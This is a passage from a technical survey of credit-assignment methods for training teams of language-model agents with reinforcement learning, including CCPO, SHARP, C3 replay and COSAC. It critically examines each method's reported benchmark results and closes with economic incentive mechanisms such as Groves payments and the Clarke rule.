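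MAGRPO therefore compares runs with each other but never compares an agent with its teammates. The comparison between runs is also less fair for agents that speak later. Ordinary GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, but a team's runs diverge after the first message, so later agents respond to different prompts in each run. *MAS-OPD* (2026) describes this problem. For example, MAGRPO compares an agent that received a bad plan with copies of the same agent that received good ones.

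### CCPO: answering with and without the plan

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* replaces the shared score with the difference that one agent's presence makes. Its method, CCPO, trains a pair of agents. A Thinker writes some reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. For each problem, CCPO computes the Thinker's credit as follows:

1. The Thinker writes four pieces of reasoning, and the Solver answers once with each.
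2. The Solver also answers the problem four times without any help.
3. The Thinker's raw credit in each run is the reward of the joint answer minus the reward of one of the solo answers.
4. CCPO standardises this difference, using a running mean and standard deviation from earlier training, and squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1 with the function tanh.
5. As in GRPO, it subtracts the mean of the four results and divides by their standard deviation.

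The table works through one problem, assuming a running mean of zero.

| Run | Joint answer | Solo answer | Difference | Advantage, shared reward | Thinker's advantage, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | +1.41 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1.41 |

Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so the Solver trains on a mixture of the standardised joint and solo rewards:

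g · joint + (1 − g) · solo

The weight g is above one half if the Thinker has helped on average, and below one half if it has done harm.

The solo answers in the table have no connection to the reasoning they are paired with, so the credits don't show that the reasoning was useful in run 2 and redundant in run 1, although they seem to. Swapping the first two solo answers would swap the credits for those runs. The paper requires this independence because it makes the solo reward a valid baseline, one that leaves the average update unchanged. But step 5 already subtracts the group's mean as a baseline, which cancels the average level of the solo rewards and leaves mostly noise from them.

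Suppose the Solver can always solve the problem alone, so all four solo rewards are 1. The differences are then 0, 0, −1 and −1, which step 5 turns into +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same advantages as with the shared reward. The paper argues that a redundant agent gets zero credit and so no undeserved reinforcement. The Thinker's first two raw credits are zero here, but step 5 turns them into advantages of +1, and the Thinker trains on those.

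The experiments used 7,500 training problems from the MATH dataset and five mathematics benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the shared reward and then with CCPO, both using GRPO.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 60.0 → 61.0 | 51.8 → 53.4 | 75.4 → 77.6 | 78.0 → 79.4 |
| AIME25 | – | – | 13.3 → 10.0 | 13.3 → 6.7 |
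| AMC23 | 20.0 → 35.0 | 25.0 → 35.0 | 57.5 → 45.0 | 42.5 → 52.5 |
| Gaokao2023 | 43.9 → 41.6 | 38.7 → 39.5 | 57.7 → 59.7 | 58.7 → 57.4 |
| Minerva Math | 13.6 → 14.7 | 16.5 → 20.2 | 24.6 → 26.1 | 26.8 → 27.9 |

CCPO scored higher in 13 of the 18 comparisons, including all four on MATH500. However, each result comes from a single training run, and a score on 500 problems has a margin of error of about 4 points. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so its large differences amount to four to six problems. CCPO also used more computation because it needs the solo answers.

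With GSPO, a variant of GRPO that limits the update for each answer as a whole, CCPO's advantage over the shared reward mostly disappeared. Across two models and one mixed pair, CCPO beat the shared reward in 7 of 15 comparisons, tied in 3 and lost in 5. On MATH500, it raised Qwen2.5 1.5B from 57.8 to 59.2 per cent, lowered Olmo 3 7B from 87.0 to 84.4, and left the mixed pair almost unchanged (87.2 and 87.0). The paper suggests that the shared reward remains competitive when the Solver can already solve many problems alone.

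Another test removed the Thinker after training with CCPO. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 61.0 to 56.4 per cent for Qwen2.5 1.5B, from 53.4 to 52.0 for Llama and from 77.6 to 76.0 for Qwen2.5 7B. The paper concludes that the Solver uses the Thinker's reasoning. But for Llama and Qwen2.5 7B, the Solver alone still scored slightly higher than the whole team trained on the shared reward, which scored 51.8 and 75.4. Much of CCPO's small gain with these two models may therefore come from a better Solver.

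### SEPO: agents that grade each other

The same paper proposes a cheaper method, SEPO, which needs no solo answers. Each agent grades itself and its partner on a fixed scale. SEPO averages an agent's own grade with the grade from its partner, using fixed weights, and converts the two averages into shares that add up to 1. An agent's bonus is its share minus its average share over the group of runs. Its reward is

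1 + 0.2 · bonus, if the final answer is correct

−1 − 0.2 · bonus, if the final answer is wrong

Suppose the Thinker's share is 0.6, the Solver's is 0.4, and each usually gets 0.5. After a correct answer, the Thinker receives a reward of 1.02 and the Solver 0.98. After a wrong answer, they receive −1.02 and −0.98, so the agent with the larger share is penalized more.

The grades shift a reward by less than 0.2, which the paper presents as a safeguard that keeps correctness dominant. The later normalisation weakens this safeguard. If every run in a group is correct, the rewards differ only in their bonuses, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation scales these differences up to a standard deviation of one. The agents' grades of each other then determine the whole update.

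SEPO did better than the shared reward in 6 of the 15 GSPO comparisons, equally well in 6 and worse in 3. Its best result was on AMC23 with the mixed pair, where accuracy rose from 72.5 to 82.5 per cent, a gain of four problems. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, accuracy on the same benchmark fell from 42.5 to 35.0 per cent.

### SHARP: a planner and its workers

*Who Deserves the Reward?* applies removal to larger teams. A planner divides a question into subtasks, and workers carry them out with tools such as web search. One model plays every role, with a different prompt for each. The paper's method, SHARP, gives each agent a reward with three parts:

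0.9 · team reward + 0.9 · marginal credit + 0.1 · tool score

The team reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The tool score measures whether the agent's tool calls were valid. To compute a worker's marginal credit, SHARP masks that worker's contribution, obtains a new final answer and subtracts the new answer's reward from the original reward. The planner's marginal credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero.

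Suppose a planner uses three workers, all of which make valid tool calls, and the answer is correct. If only the first worker's result was needed, that worker receives 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.9 and the other two receive 1.0 each. If the answer is wrong but would have been right without the first worker, that worker receives −0.8 and the others receive 0.1 each. SHARP then normalises each agent's rewards over eight runs of the same question, as in GRPO. The planner may give a worker a different subtask in each run, so comparing rewards across runs has the same weakness here as in MAGRPO.

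SHARP computes an agent's credit from a single removal, which makes it a difference reward with absence as the default, although the S stands for Shapley and the paper gives the Shapley formula. Two workers that find the same essential fact therefore both get 0, like the two agents at site A, instead of the ½ each that the Shapley value would give them.

A true Shapley value for three workers requires the reward of all eight coalitions. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* describes a way to obtain these rewards but reports no experiments. The designer replays the recorded run up to the first turn of a removed agent. From there, the remaining agents write new messages, and each removed agent contributes a fixed output, such as an empty one. Generating new messages also avoids a leak that can occur with masking. A planner often chooses its second subtask after reading the first worker's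 result, so if the mask hides that result but keeps the later exchanges, those exchanges can still reveal what the first worker found.

SHARP trains Qwen3 8B on 5,975 questions from MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions each require several facts, and tests it on four benchmarks. The closest comparison is MATPO, which also trains a planner and workers but uses only a shared reward.

| Benchmark | Single agent, GRPO | MATPO | SHARP |
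|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 45.93 | 47.00 | 50.76 |
| GAIA-text | 27.97 | 31.65 | 33.70 |
| WebWalkerQA | 7.47 | 7.47 | 8.50 |
| FRAMES | 30.20 | 37.10 | 37.29 |
| Average | 27.89 | 30.81 | 32.56 |

The paper's headline gain of 14.05 per cent over multi-agent methods is a relative improvement averaged over several baselines, one of them untrained. The gain over MATPO is 1.75 points, or about 6 per cent. On MuSiQue, the score was 47.00 without marginal credit, 47.60 with marginal credit for the planner alone, 48.00 for the workers alone, and 50.76 for both. The MuSiQue test set has 200 questions, so a score near 50 has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and these differences could be due to chance.

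Computing the credits roughly doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used fewer tokens per question, about 8,300 instead of 9,100. The share of worker calls with positive credit rose from 11.0 to 13.0 per cent, and the share with negative credit fell from 5.5 to 4.4 per cent. In the remaining calls, about five in six, removing the worker did not change the reward, so the marginal credit gave no direct information about how well the worker had done. Some of these workers may have been useless, and others may have duplicated useful work.

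Two transcripts in the paper show what the credit can and can't measure. In the first, the team is asked what percentage of the world's Jews in 1931 belonged to the group that makes up most of modern Jewry. A worker searches the web, and the team correctly answers 92. With the worker masked, the planner notes that the tool's response is missing and answers 85 from memory. The worker gets credit, although the planner would never see a masked response in normal use.

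The second question is which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker reports that formal parties did not yet exist, and the team gives that answer. Without the worker, the planner answers "Democratic-Republican". The paper classifies this worker as harmful, so the verifier evidently treated the anachronistic answer as correct. Removal credit is calculated from the reward, so any error in the reward carries over to the credit.

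### A radiology team that did better with the shared reward

Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera (2026), in *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, directly compared credit by removing an agent with a shared reward. In their system, three agents describe the left, right and central regions of a chest X-ray, and a fourth combines the descriptions into a report. All four started as copies of MedGemma 4B, a medical model, and trained together, but each has its own parameters. The team reward adds up three measures of how well the report agrees with a radiologist's in its list of diseases, its clinical facts and their relations, and its wording.

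In the removal version, the fourth agent writes the report again without one region's description. The agent for that region receives the original report's reward minus the new report's reward. The fourth agent still receives the team reward.

The table shows results on new images from the training dataset, MIMIC-CXR, and on a second dataset, IU X-ray. RadGraph measures clinical facts, CheXbert measures disease labels, and GREEN is a language model's assessment of clinical accuracy. Higher scores are better for all three.

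| Dataset and method | RadGraph | CheXbert | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR: team without training | 0.106 | 0.309 | 0.344 |
| MIMIC-CXR: one trained agent | 0.299 | 0.502 | 0.377 |
| MIMIC-CXR: team, removal reward | 0.292 | 0.518 | 0.369 |
| MIMIC-CXR: team, shared reward | 0.316 | 0.556 | 0.398 |
| IU X-ray: team without training | 0.141 | 0.348 | 0.649 |
| IU X-ray: one trained agent | 0.358 | 0.495 | 0.629 |
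| IU X-ray: team, removal reward | 0.349 | 0.478 | 0.614 |
| IU X-ray: team, shared reward | 0.365 | 0.516 | 0.659 |

The removal reward did worse than the shared reward on all three measures in both datasets, and on the paper's four measures of wording. On IU X-ray it did worse than a single trained agent. The table gives no margins of error, so it's unclear how much the results would change in a second training run.

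Baba and colleagues attribute the result to the unfamiliar situation that removing an agent creates. In normal use, the fourth agent always receives three descriptions. When one is missing, the quality of the new report depends partly on how well the fourth agent copes with the gap, so the difference reflects that ability as well as the missing description's value. They conclude that a shared reward is sufficient for short, structured tasks like this one.

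Subtracting the reward of the rewritten report could hurt by adding noise. If the regional agents don't read one another's descriptions, that reward doesn't depend on what the removed agent wrote. By the theory of baselines, subtracting it then leaves the average update unchanged, apart from the effects of normalisation. But each rewritten report contains fresh randomness, and an agent in an unfamiliar situation may be especially erratic.

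### The bias of ablation

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) state the objection about unfamiliar situations as a theorem in *The Trace Is the State*. Their Proposition 1 compares what a later agent reads when an earlier agent is present with what it reads when an empty message replaces that agent. It assumes that the earlier agent doesn't always write an empty message and that the later agent's prompt contains earlier messages word for word.

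The proposition measures the gap between the two situations by their total variation distance, TV. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two situations give to any event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For a later agent that reads the message, the proposition states that

TV ≥ 1 − (probability that the earlier agent writes an empty message)

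A working agent almost never writes an empty message, so the distance is close to 1. After a removal, almost everything the later agent reads is input it would never see in normal operation.

This doesn't yet mean that the credit is wrong. The later agent might do equally well in both situations. The second half of the proposition limits the resulting error B:

B = (average reward with the agent present) − (average reward with the agent removed)

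|B| ≤ (range of expected rewards over what the later agent might read) · TV

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a distance near 1, this limit can be as high as 1, so it barely constrains the size of B. But it implies that B is zero if the later agent's success doesn't depend on what it reads, or if the message never reaches a later agent.

Whether B counts as an error depends on the question. It is the correct answer to "What is this agent's presence worth?" But a policy gradient needs to know whether one message is better than the others the agent might have written. Let Q(a) be the team's expected reward after message a, V the average over the messages the agent normally writes, and Q(∅) the expected reward after an empty message. The removal credit is then

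Q(a) − Q(∅) = [Q(a) − V] + [V − Q(∅)]

The first bracket is the message's advantage. The second is B, which doesn't depend on a, so it shifts the credit of every message at that point by the same amount. Running the team more often improves the estimates of V and Q(∅) but can't remove this offset, because the true difference between them stays the same.

Suppose a planner writes one of three plans with equal probability, and the plans lead to a correct answer 80, 60 and 40 per cent of the time. The table gives the credits in percentage points for a solver that performs well without a plan and for one that doesn't.

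| Plan | Advantage | Removal credit, solver gets 50% without a plan | Removal credit, solver gets 20% without a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +20 | +30 | +60 |
| Second | 0 | +10 | +40 |
| Third | −20 | −10 | +20 |

The plans rank in the same order in every column. With the second solver, however, even the worst plan earns positive credit, because the credit mostly reflects how poorly that solver performs without a plan. This offset disappears if training subtracts the average credit of several plans for the same question, but it remains when a designer compares credits across agents or across different points in a run. SHARP makes such comparisons when it averages the workers' credits to reward the planner and when it counts workers as useful or harmful.

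Chen and colleagues measured the offset in a team of three: a Reasoner that plans, an Actor that writes a solution, and a Verifier that gives the final answer. All three were Qwen3 4B without further training. For each of 150 MATH500 questions, they sampled four messages from the Reasoner, continued each one four times, and compared the average reward with the reward after an empty message.

They focused mainly on 52 questions where the final answer depended strongly on the Reasoner's message and the sampled messages differed in estimated value. The average offset on these questions was only +0.02 because positive and negative offsets nearly cancelled. Ignoring the sign, the average size was 0.20, or 20 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. On the other 98 questions, the average size was 0.135. In 23 of these 98, the message strongly affected the answer but the sampled messages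 all had the same estimated value, and the offset was exactly zero for 22 of the 23. The team almost always either solved these questions every time or failed every time, with or without the Reasoner. Replacing the empty message with a placeholder made no detectable difference.

The figure of 0.20 probably overstates the true offsets. A success rate from 16 continuations has a standard error of up to 0.125, and the runs with the empty message add their own error. These errors average out in the signed figure but not in the unsigned one. The offset could be larger in a team whose later agents need information they can only get from an earlier one. In this team, the Actor and Verifier read the original question as well, so they could often manage without the Reasoner.

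## Language-model teams: credit by replaying or modelling alternatives, 2026

A designer can compare a planner's message with other messages the planner might have written, instead of with an empty one. The later agents then always receive a plan, as they do in normal operation. Chen and colleagues do this in C3, short for credit assignment by counterfactual continuation. The approach is still unusual. Zhang selected 84 works for a survey of reinforcement learning in language-model teams up to May 2026. Two of them give a training signal to individual messages, and only C3 estimates counterfactual credit for those messages.

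### Restarting a run from its record

FLARE could replay a fire because it saved the whole state of the simulation. A team whose agents communicate only in writing produces a similar record anyway. If the record contains everything that affects the rest of the run, it is the system's full state. Chen and colleagues express this as a condition on probabilities:

P(later messages, reward | record, new message) = P(later messages, reward | true state, new message)

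When the condition holds, C3 computes credit as follows:

1. It freezes a copy of the current policies, runs the team on a problem and saves the text.
2. At a given message, it samples n alternatives from the same agent with the same prompt.
3. It restores the text written before that message, inserts one alternative and lets the later agents finish the run. It does this c times for each alternative.
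4. It averages the c rewards to get the alternative's estimated value, Q̂.
5. It subtracts the average value of the other alternatives and uses the result as the advantage in a PPO update.

With equal numbers of continuations, the credit of alternative j is

Âⱼ = Q̂ⱼ − Σₖ≠ⱼ Q̂ₖ / (n − 1)

The subtracted term is a leave-one-out baseline, which meets the usual condition for a baseline because it excludes the message being evaluated. Including that message would multiply every credit by (n − 1)/n, as in the training of Kimi K2.5.

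In the earlier example, three equally likely plans led to correct answers 80, 60 and 40 per cent of the time. If a group contains one of each and the estimates are exact, the credits are +30, 0 and −30 percentage points. Over many groups, the other plans in the 80 per cent plan's group average 60 per cent, so its credit averages +20 points, which is its true advantage. The calculation doesn't use the solver's performance without a plan. C3 therefore estimates the same kind of advantage as COMA, but it samples the alternatives instead of listing them all, and it runs the rest of the team instead of using a critic.

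Chen and colleagues prove that this credit is unbiased if the record captures the full state, if the alternatives and continuations are independent draws from the frozen policies, and if the number of continuations doesn't depend on the results. The first condition is the hardest to meet, and they distinguish three cases. If the record includes every tool result, stored memory and decision about who acts next, replay is exact apart from sampling noise. If a random component is missing from the record but the system can draw it again from the same distribution, the credit is still unbiased but noisier. If something hidden affects the outcome and the system can neither restore nor redraw it, the credit is not guaranteed to be unbiased.

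### How noisy the credit is

Let σ² be the variance of the reward after a given alternative. An average over c continuations has a variance of σ²/c, and the baseline, which averages n − 1 such values, adds σ²/((n − 1)c). With B = nc continuations in all, the variance of the credit is

σ²/c + σ²/((n − 1)c) = σ²n² / (B(n − 1))

With four alternatives and four continuations each, the variance of the credit is 16σ²/(16 · 3) = σ²/3. If half the runs succeed, σ² is 1/4 and the credit has a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. This exceeds the best plan's 20-point advantage in the example, so training still has to average over many problems. Splitting the same 16 continuations between two alternatives would lower the variance to σ²/4 but leave only one comparison.

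The measured noise was between 0.90 and 1.07 times the predicted amount in six teams whose runs contained 2 to 10 messages. Chen and colleagues emphasise that the formula has no term for the number of agents. Team size can still matter, because σ² includes the randomness of every agent that acts later. In their data, σ² was about 0.09 after the opening message in a 2-agent chain and 0.20 in a 10-agent chain. In a larger team, a fixed budget also has to cover more messages. Eight continuations spread over five messages leave fewer than two alternatives for each, which is too few to compare.

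To measure reliability, Chen and colleagues split the four continuations of each alternative in half and calculated the rank correlation between the credits from the two halves. The table shows the results for each team's opening message, with four alternatives.

| Team | Variance of the alternatives' true values | Noise variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-agent chain | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.64 |
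| 2 agents, two turns each | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.46 |
| Planner, 2 parallel solvers, integrator | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.28 |
| 3-agent chain | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 |
| 5-agent chain | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
| 10-agent chain | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.01 |

If S is the variance of the true values and N is the noise variance, the theoretical reliability is S/(S + 2N), which matches all six results to within 0.04. From the shortest chain to the longest, the noise roughly doubles, but the differences in value shrink by a factor of about 25. The first agent in the 10-agent chain only restates the problem, and the alternative restatements are about equally good. By the same formula, matching the 2-agent chain's reliability would take on the order of a hundred continuations per alternative in each half instead of two. The test covered only the opening message, and later messages in the long chain may matter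 more. The test also excluded problems on which either half gave every alternative the same credit, which made up between 31 and 67 per cent of each set.

Reusing random numbers, as in the wildfire replays, could reduce the noise. A language model can choose each word fragment by adding a random number to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) label these numbers by turn, line and position, so a replay with one changed decision uses the same numbers in all later turns. The average credit stays correct, and its variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. In tests on a single agent that answered questions by searching, the share of credits with the wrong sign fell from 21.7 to 6.9 per cent. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the agent answered 42.7 per cent of questions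 correctly, compared with 40.3 per cent for a method that used independent replays and generated as much text. The technique requires tools that always return the same result for the same query, and Surio and colleagues did not test it on a team.

### Replay compared with a critic

In the wildfire study, the replays were too noisy to show whether the critics ranked actions correctly. Chen and colleagues were able to test this with a version of their team with only the Reasoner and the Actor. They collected 500 plan-writing decisions on mathematics problems, with four alternative plans for each decision and four continuations for each plan. They trained a critic on 400 of these decisions to predict a plan's average reward from the text. For the other 100, they ran 16 new continuations per plan as a reference.

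C3 estimated credit from its own four continuations, and these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference. The critic's estimates had a correlation of 0.29, and two or four times as much training data did not close the gap. The reference was noisy. A second set of 16 continuations had a correlation of 0.73 with the first, which is a practical ceiling for any estimate judged against the reference.

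The critic needs no continuations once it is trained, whereas C3 used 16 for each decision it ranked. The critic was also a small text encoder, and a larger model might do better. But the result shows that a critic trained on real outcomes can rank the alternatives poorly as well as misjudge the size of their credit.

### Training with C3

For training, Chen and colleagues gave every method eight complete runs per problem. C3 arranged them as a tree, with two plans and four solutions for each. The solutions measure the value of the plan they follow and also serve as alternatives to one another. Suppose three of the four solutions for the first plan are correct, but only one of the four for the second.

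| Plan | Credit for the plan | Credit for a correct solution | Credit for a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.50 | +0.33 | −1.00 |
| Second | −0.50 | +1.00 | −0.33 |

The Reasoner is penalised for its bad plan, and the Actor gets the most credit for solving the problem despite it. MAGRPO's shared score would give both agents +1 for that run.

With Qwen3 4B and five training runs per method, the team scored 82.8 per cent on MATH500 with C3, 74.5 with MAGRPO and 69.3 with MAPPO. C3's lead over MAGRPO was 8.3 points (95 per cent interval 7.5 to 9.1). On three other benchmarks, the differences between C3 and MAGRPO were small enough to be due to chance. Two of these benchmarks were elementary tests on which the untrained model already scored near the maximum, and the third had only 30 problems.

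The agents in this experiment could write at most 512 tokens per message. When Chen and colleagues raised the limit to 2,048, the team scored 88.5 on MATH500 before any training, 88.9 after training with MAPPO and 89.5 with C3. MAGRPO reached 89.0 but then became unstable, and its final model scored 1.9. Much of C3's 8-point lead may therefore come from teaching the team to finish within 512 tokens. With the longer limit, C3 raised the average across four benchmarks from 63.0 to 65.3 and MAPPO to 64.2, but each figure comes from a single trained model.

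C3 also used the fewest training tokens. With the longer limit, it used 120.0 million, compared with 191.9 million for MAPPO and 213.6 million for MAGRPO. Its tree contains 10 messages per problem (two plans and eight solutions), whereas eight separate runs contain 16. With the Verifier added, C3 used 418.4 million tokens and MAPPO used 616.1 million.

### What text does not restore

Even a complete record doesn't reproduce the original computation exactly. When a model processes text that it wrote earlier, the hardware may add the same numbers in a different order, depending on what else it is processing. This changes the rounding errors, which changes the probabilities of the next word. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured the effect on credit for single tokens, at points where the model gave two tokens nearly equal probability. It compared continuations from the model's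 saved internal state with continuations from reprocessed text, using the same random seeds.

In the main test, re-reading the text changed the sign of the credit in 33.8 per cent of cases, counting changes to or from zero. Repeating the run from the saved state changed it in 15.1 per cent. Across six set-ups, the gap between these two rates ranged from 14 to 28 percentage points. Few credits switched between positive and negative, and the average error was close to zero. For C3, which averages over many messages, this should mean extra noise with little or no bias. The effect matters more for methods that pick out a few decisive tokens, because re-reading changed which tokens they would select. In a smaller test, software that always adds numbers in the same order removed the effect completely.

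The environment is harder to restore than the conversation. If a coding agent has changed files, restoring the conversation doesn't undo those changes. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) restarted coding agents partway through their tasks by opening a fresh copy of the software environment and repeating every earlier command. This rebuilt 707 of 708 environments exactly, because the commands ran in isolation and gave the same results each time. The method can't rebuild the earlier state of a live website or of an exchange with a customer who has already replied.

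Gonuguntla also tested whether a designer could skip the replay and reuse the rest of the recorded run. When a different model took over early in a task, the new run matched only the first 3 to 8 per cent of the remaining recorded steps before diverging. Even restarts with the same model and no deliberate randomness diverged in about half of cases for one model and more than 90 per cent for another. The agents solved very few of the tasks, so the experiment gives better evidence about how runs diverge than about how rewards change.

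### COSAC and the sequential aristocrat utility

Each C3 continuation also needs a reward. Checking a mathematics answer takes almost no resources, but a long software test or a trial with a robot can take many. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) predicts the extra rewards with a simple model instead of measuring them. It is designed for teams whose members each act once, in a fixed order.

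They start by adapting Wolpert and Tumer's aristocrat utility, which holds all the other agents' actions fixed, to agents that take turns. The sequential aristocrat utility fixes only the earlier actions and subtracts the average reward that follows from them:

R − E[R | actions before agent k]

Averaged over what the later agents do, agent k's credit is

E[R | actions up to and including k] − E[R | actions before k]

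C3 estimates this advantage. Each agent's second term equals the previous agent's first term, so the credits in one run add up to that run's expected reward minus the team's average reward on the problem. As with Shapley values, no credit is lost or counted twice, but C3 doesn't need to average over different orders of agents because the team acts in an actual order.

To estimate the credit, COSAC assumes that the reward is approximately a sum of separate contributions:

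R ≈ φ₁(a₁) + φ₂(a₂) + … + φ_K(a_K)

It finds the φ values by ridge regression on the current batch of runs. This minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on the squares of the φ values, which keeps rare actions from getting extreme ones. The contributions of earlier agents cancel out of agent k's credit, leaving two parts:

direct effect = φₖ(aₖ) − average of φₖ over agent k's policy

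downstream effect = Σⱼ>ₖ (E[φⱼ | actions up to and including k] − E[φⱼ | actions before k])

Suppose a planner writes a long or a short plan with equal probability, and a programmer then either tests the program or doesn't. The regression gives 0.1 for a long plan, 0.2 for a short one, 0.6 for testing and 0.2 for not testing. The programmer tests 90 per cent of the time after a long plan and 40 per cent after a short one, so its expected contribution is 0.56 or 0.36 respectively. The long plan has a direct effect of 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05 and a downstream effect of 0.56 − 0.46 = +0.10. Its credit is the sum of the two, +0.05, even though the short plan has the better direct effect.

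COSAC estimates the downstream effect by having the later agents write several new continuations and scoring them with the regression, so it doesn't need to run them in the environment or collect real rewards for them. In simulations, including the downstream effect helped only when later agents strongly followed earlier ones. Otherwise, the direct effect alone did as well or slightly better.

Language models rarely repeat a message, so the regression needs messages sorted into categories. For multiple-choice questions, Deshmukh and colleagues used the chosen answer as the category. For programming, they used a small text encoder to sort each agent's messages into four to eight categories by similarity. The regression assigns the same direct effect to two messages in the same category, even if one contains a fatal bug.

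### Results with COSAC

Deshmukh and colleagues first used a simulated task where they could calculate the true credit and each agent chose one of four actions. With 16 agents and a purely additive reward, the mean squared error of COSAC's credit was about half of C3's and one thirtieth of MAGRPO's. They then trained teams with each method, using the same number of reward evaluations, on rewards with and without interactions. With two agents, MAGRPO had a slightly smaller average shortfall from the best reward than COSAC (0.116 against 0.125). With ten agents, COSAC's shortfall was 0.102, MAGRPO's 0.125 and C3's 0.273.

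C3 did badly because its replays used up the reward budget, leaving it with fewer updates. Deshmukh and colleagues count the replays on top of ordinary runs, whereas in Chen and colleagues' tree the replays are the training runs. The comparison is therefore less favourable to C3 than the two-agent design in its own paper.

They next trained four Qwen3 0.6B agents to answer science questions in turn. In one run, the agents answered A, D, D and A, and the correct answer was A. MAGRPO gave all four a credit of −0.016, while COSAC gave them +0.040, −0.109, −0.109 and +0.138. When the reward depended on agreeing on the correct answer, the average reward during training was 0.721 with COSAC, 0.663 with MAGRPO and 0.564 with C3. When the reward depended on each agent's own correctness, MAGRPO finished slightly ahead of COSAC. There were only ten questions, and each team was scored on the one question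 it trained on, so these figures measure speed of learning and not general skill.

In the programming test, a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser worked on ten small tasks. The average reward during training was 0.948 with COSAC and 0.867 with MAGRPO, so COSAC's shortfall from a perfect score was 61 per cent smaller. But one task, converting degrees to radians, accounts for 81 per cent of the gain. Without that task, the shortfall is 24 per cent smaller. COSAC did better on four of the ten tasks, tied on two and did worse on four. The two methods ended with the same reward in 22 of 30 paired runs.

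### When contributions interact

A sum of separate contributions can't represent every reward. In a game that Deshmukh and colleagues call sequential XOR, two agents each pick one of four numbers, and the second sees the first's choice. The team earns +1 if both numbers are even or both are odd, and −1 otherwise. An additive model would need

φ₁(even) + φ₂(even) = 1 and φ₁(odd) + φ₂(odd) = 1

φ₁(even) + φ₂(odd) = −1 and φ₁(odd) + φ₂(even) = −1

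The first line adds up to 2 and the second to −2, but both contain the same four terms, so no solution exists. An additive model has similar trouble with the three-site problem, because it gives site A the same value whether or not a teammate is already there.

The remedy is to add a term for every pair of actions. On the XOR game, this reduced the mean squared error of the second agent's credit from 1.74 to 0.64. The team's average shortfall fell from 0.144 to 0.084, compared with 0.104 for MAGRPO. But when the reward was additive, the extra terms made the credit noisier and raised the shortfall from 0.160 to 0.183. The number of terms also grows quickly. Ten agents with four actions each need 40 individual terms and 720 pair terms, and a reward that depends on three agents at once would need triples. C3 runs the real team, so it handles any interaction without having to choose which terms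 to include.

### What each method costs

The table counts the work in one update for a chain of four agents, with eight ordinary runs of the same problem. For each of the first three agents, removal leaves that agent out and reruns the agents after it. Replay tries one alternative to each message and continues each alternative once, which is the minimum needed for a comparison. The fitted model uses four simulated continuations per agent, as in COSAC's language-model experiments.

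| Method | Messages written | Rewards computed | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 32 | 8 | Nothing |
| Critic (MAPPO) | 32 | 8 | A second network, trained alongside the agents |
| Removal | 80 | 32 | Later agents that can cope with a missing message |
| Replay (separate alternatives) | 112 | 40 | A complete record |
| Replay (tree, two alternatives per step) | 30 | 16 | A complete record |
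| Fitted model (COSAC) | 224 | 8 | Message categories and a regression |

The tree requires fewer messages because its branches share the early ones, but it produces only two alternatives for the opening message and doubles in size with each additional agent. A 10-agent tree would need 2,046 messages and 1,024 rewards. COSAC requires computing the fewest rewards of the counterfactual methods but generating the most text, so it saves money only when a reward costs more than the messages needed to avoid computing it. For mathematics problems with a known answer, it would be the most expensive method in the table.

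## Whether counterfactual credit gives the right incentives

Removal, replay and fitted models all estimate credit, but even perfectly accurate credit can reward the wrong behaviour if agents pursue it in ways the designer did not foresee. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1970s, because the people they design rules for have goals of their own. In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) considered a conglomerate whose head wants the managers of its semi-autonomous divisions to report accurately and decide well, as if they formed a team, but can influence them only through the rule that sets their pay.

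### Groves payments and the Clarke rule

Suppose a group has to make one decision, and member j values decision k at vⱼ(k), which only j knows. Everyone reports their values, and an organiser picks the decision k* with the highest reported total. In the notation of Parkes (2004), in *On Learnable Mechanism Design*, slightly simplified, a Groves payment gives member i

Σⱼ≠ᵢ v̂ⱼ(k*) − hᵢ(the others' reports)

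where v̂ⱼ is what member j reported. Member i also enjoys the decision itself, worth vᵢ(k*). The two together equal the total value of the decision, taking the others at their word, minus a term that i can't affect. An honest report makes the organiser maximise exactly this quantity, so member i can't do better by lying, whatever the others report. Factored credit has the same form, G − h(z₋ᵢ), and works for the same reason.

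The best-known choice of h follows Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*:

hᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ v̂ⱼ(k*₋ᵢ)

Here k*₋ᵢ is the decision that would be best for the others if i were absent. If two people bid 10 and 7 for an item, the higher bidder wins it, pays 7 and gains 3, which is how much the winner's presence raises the total value. *Incentive-based Decentralization* states the principle as charging each person what their choice costs everyone else, or paying them what others gain from it.

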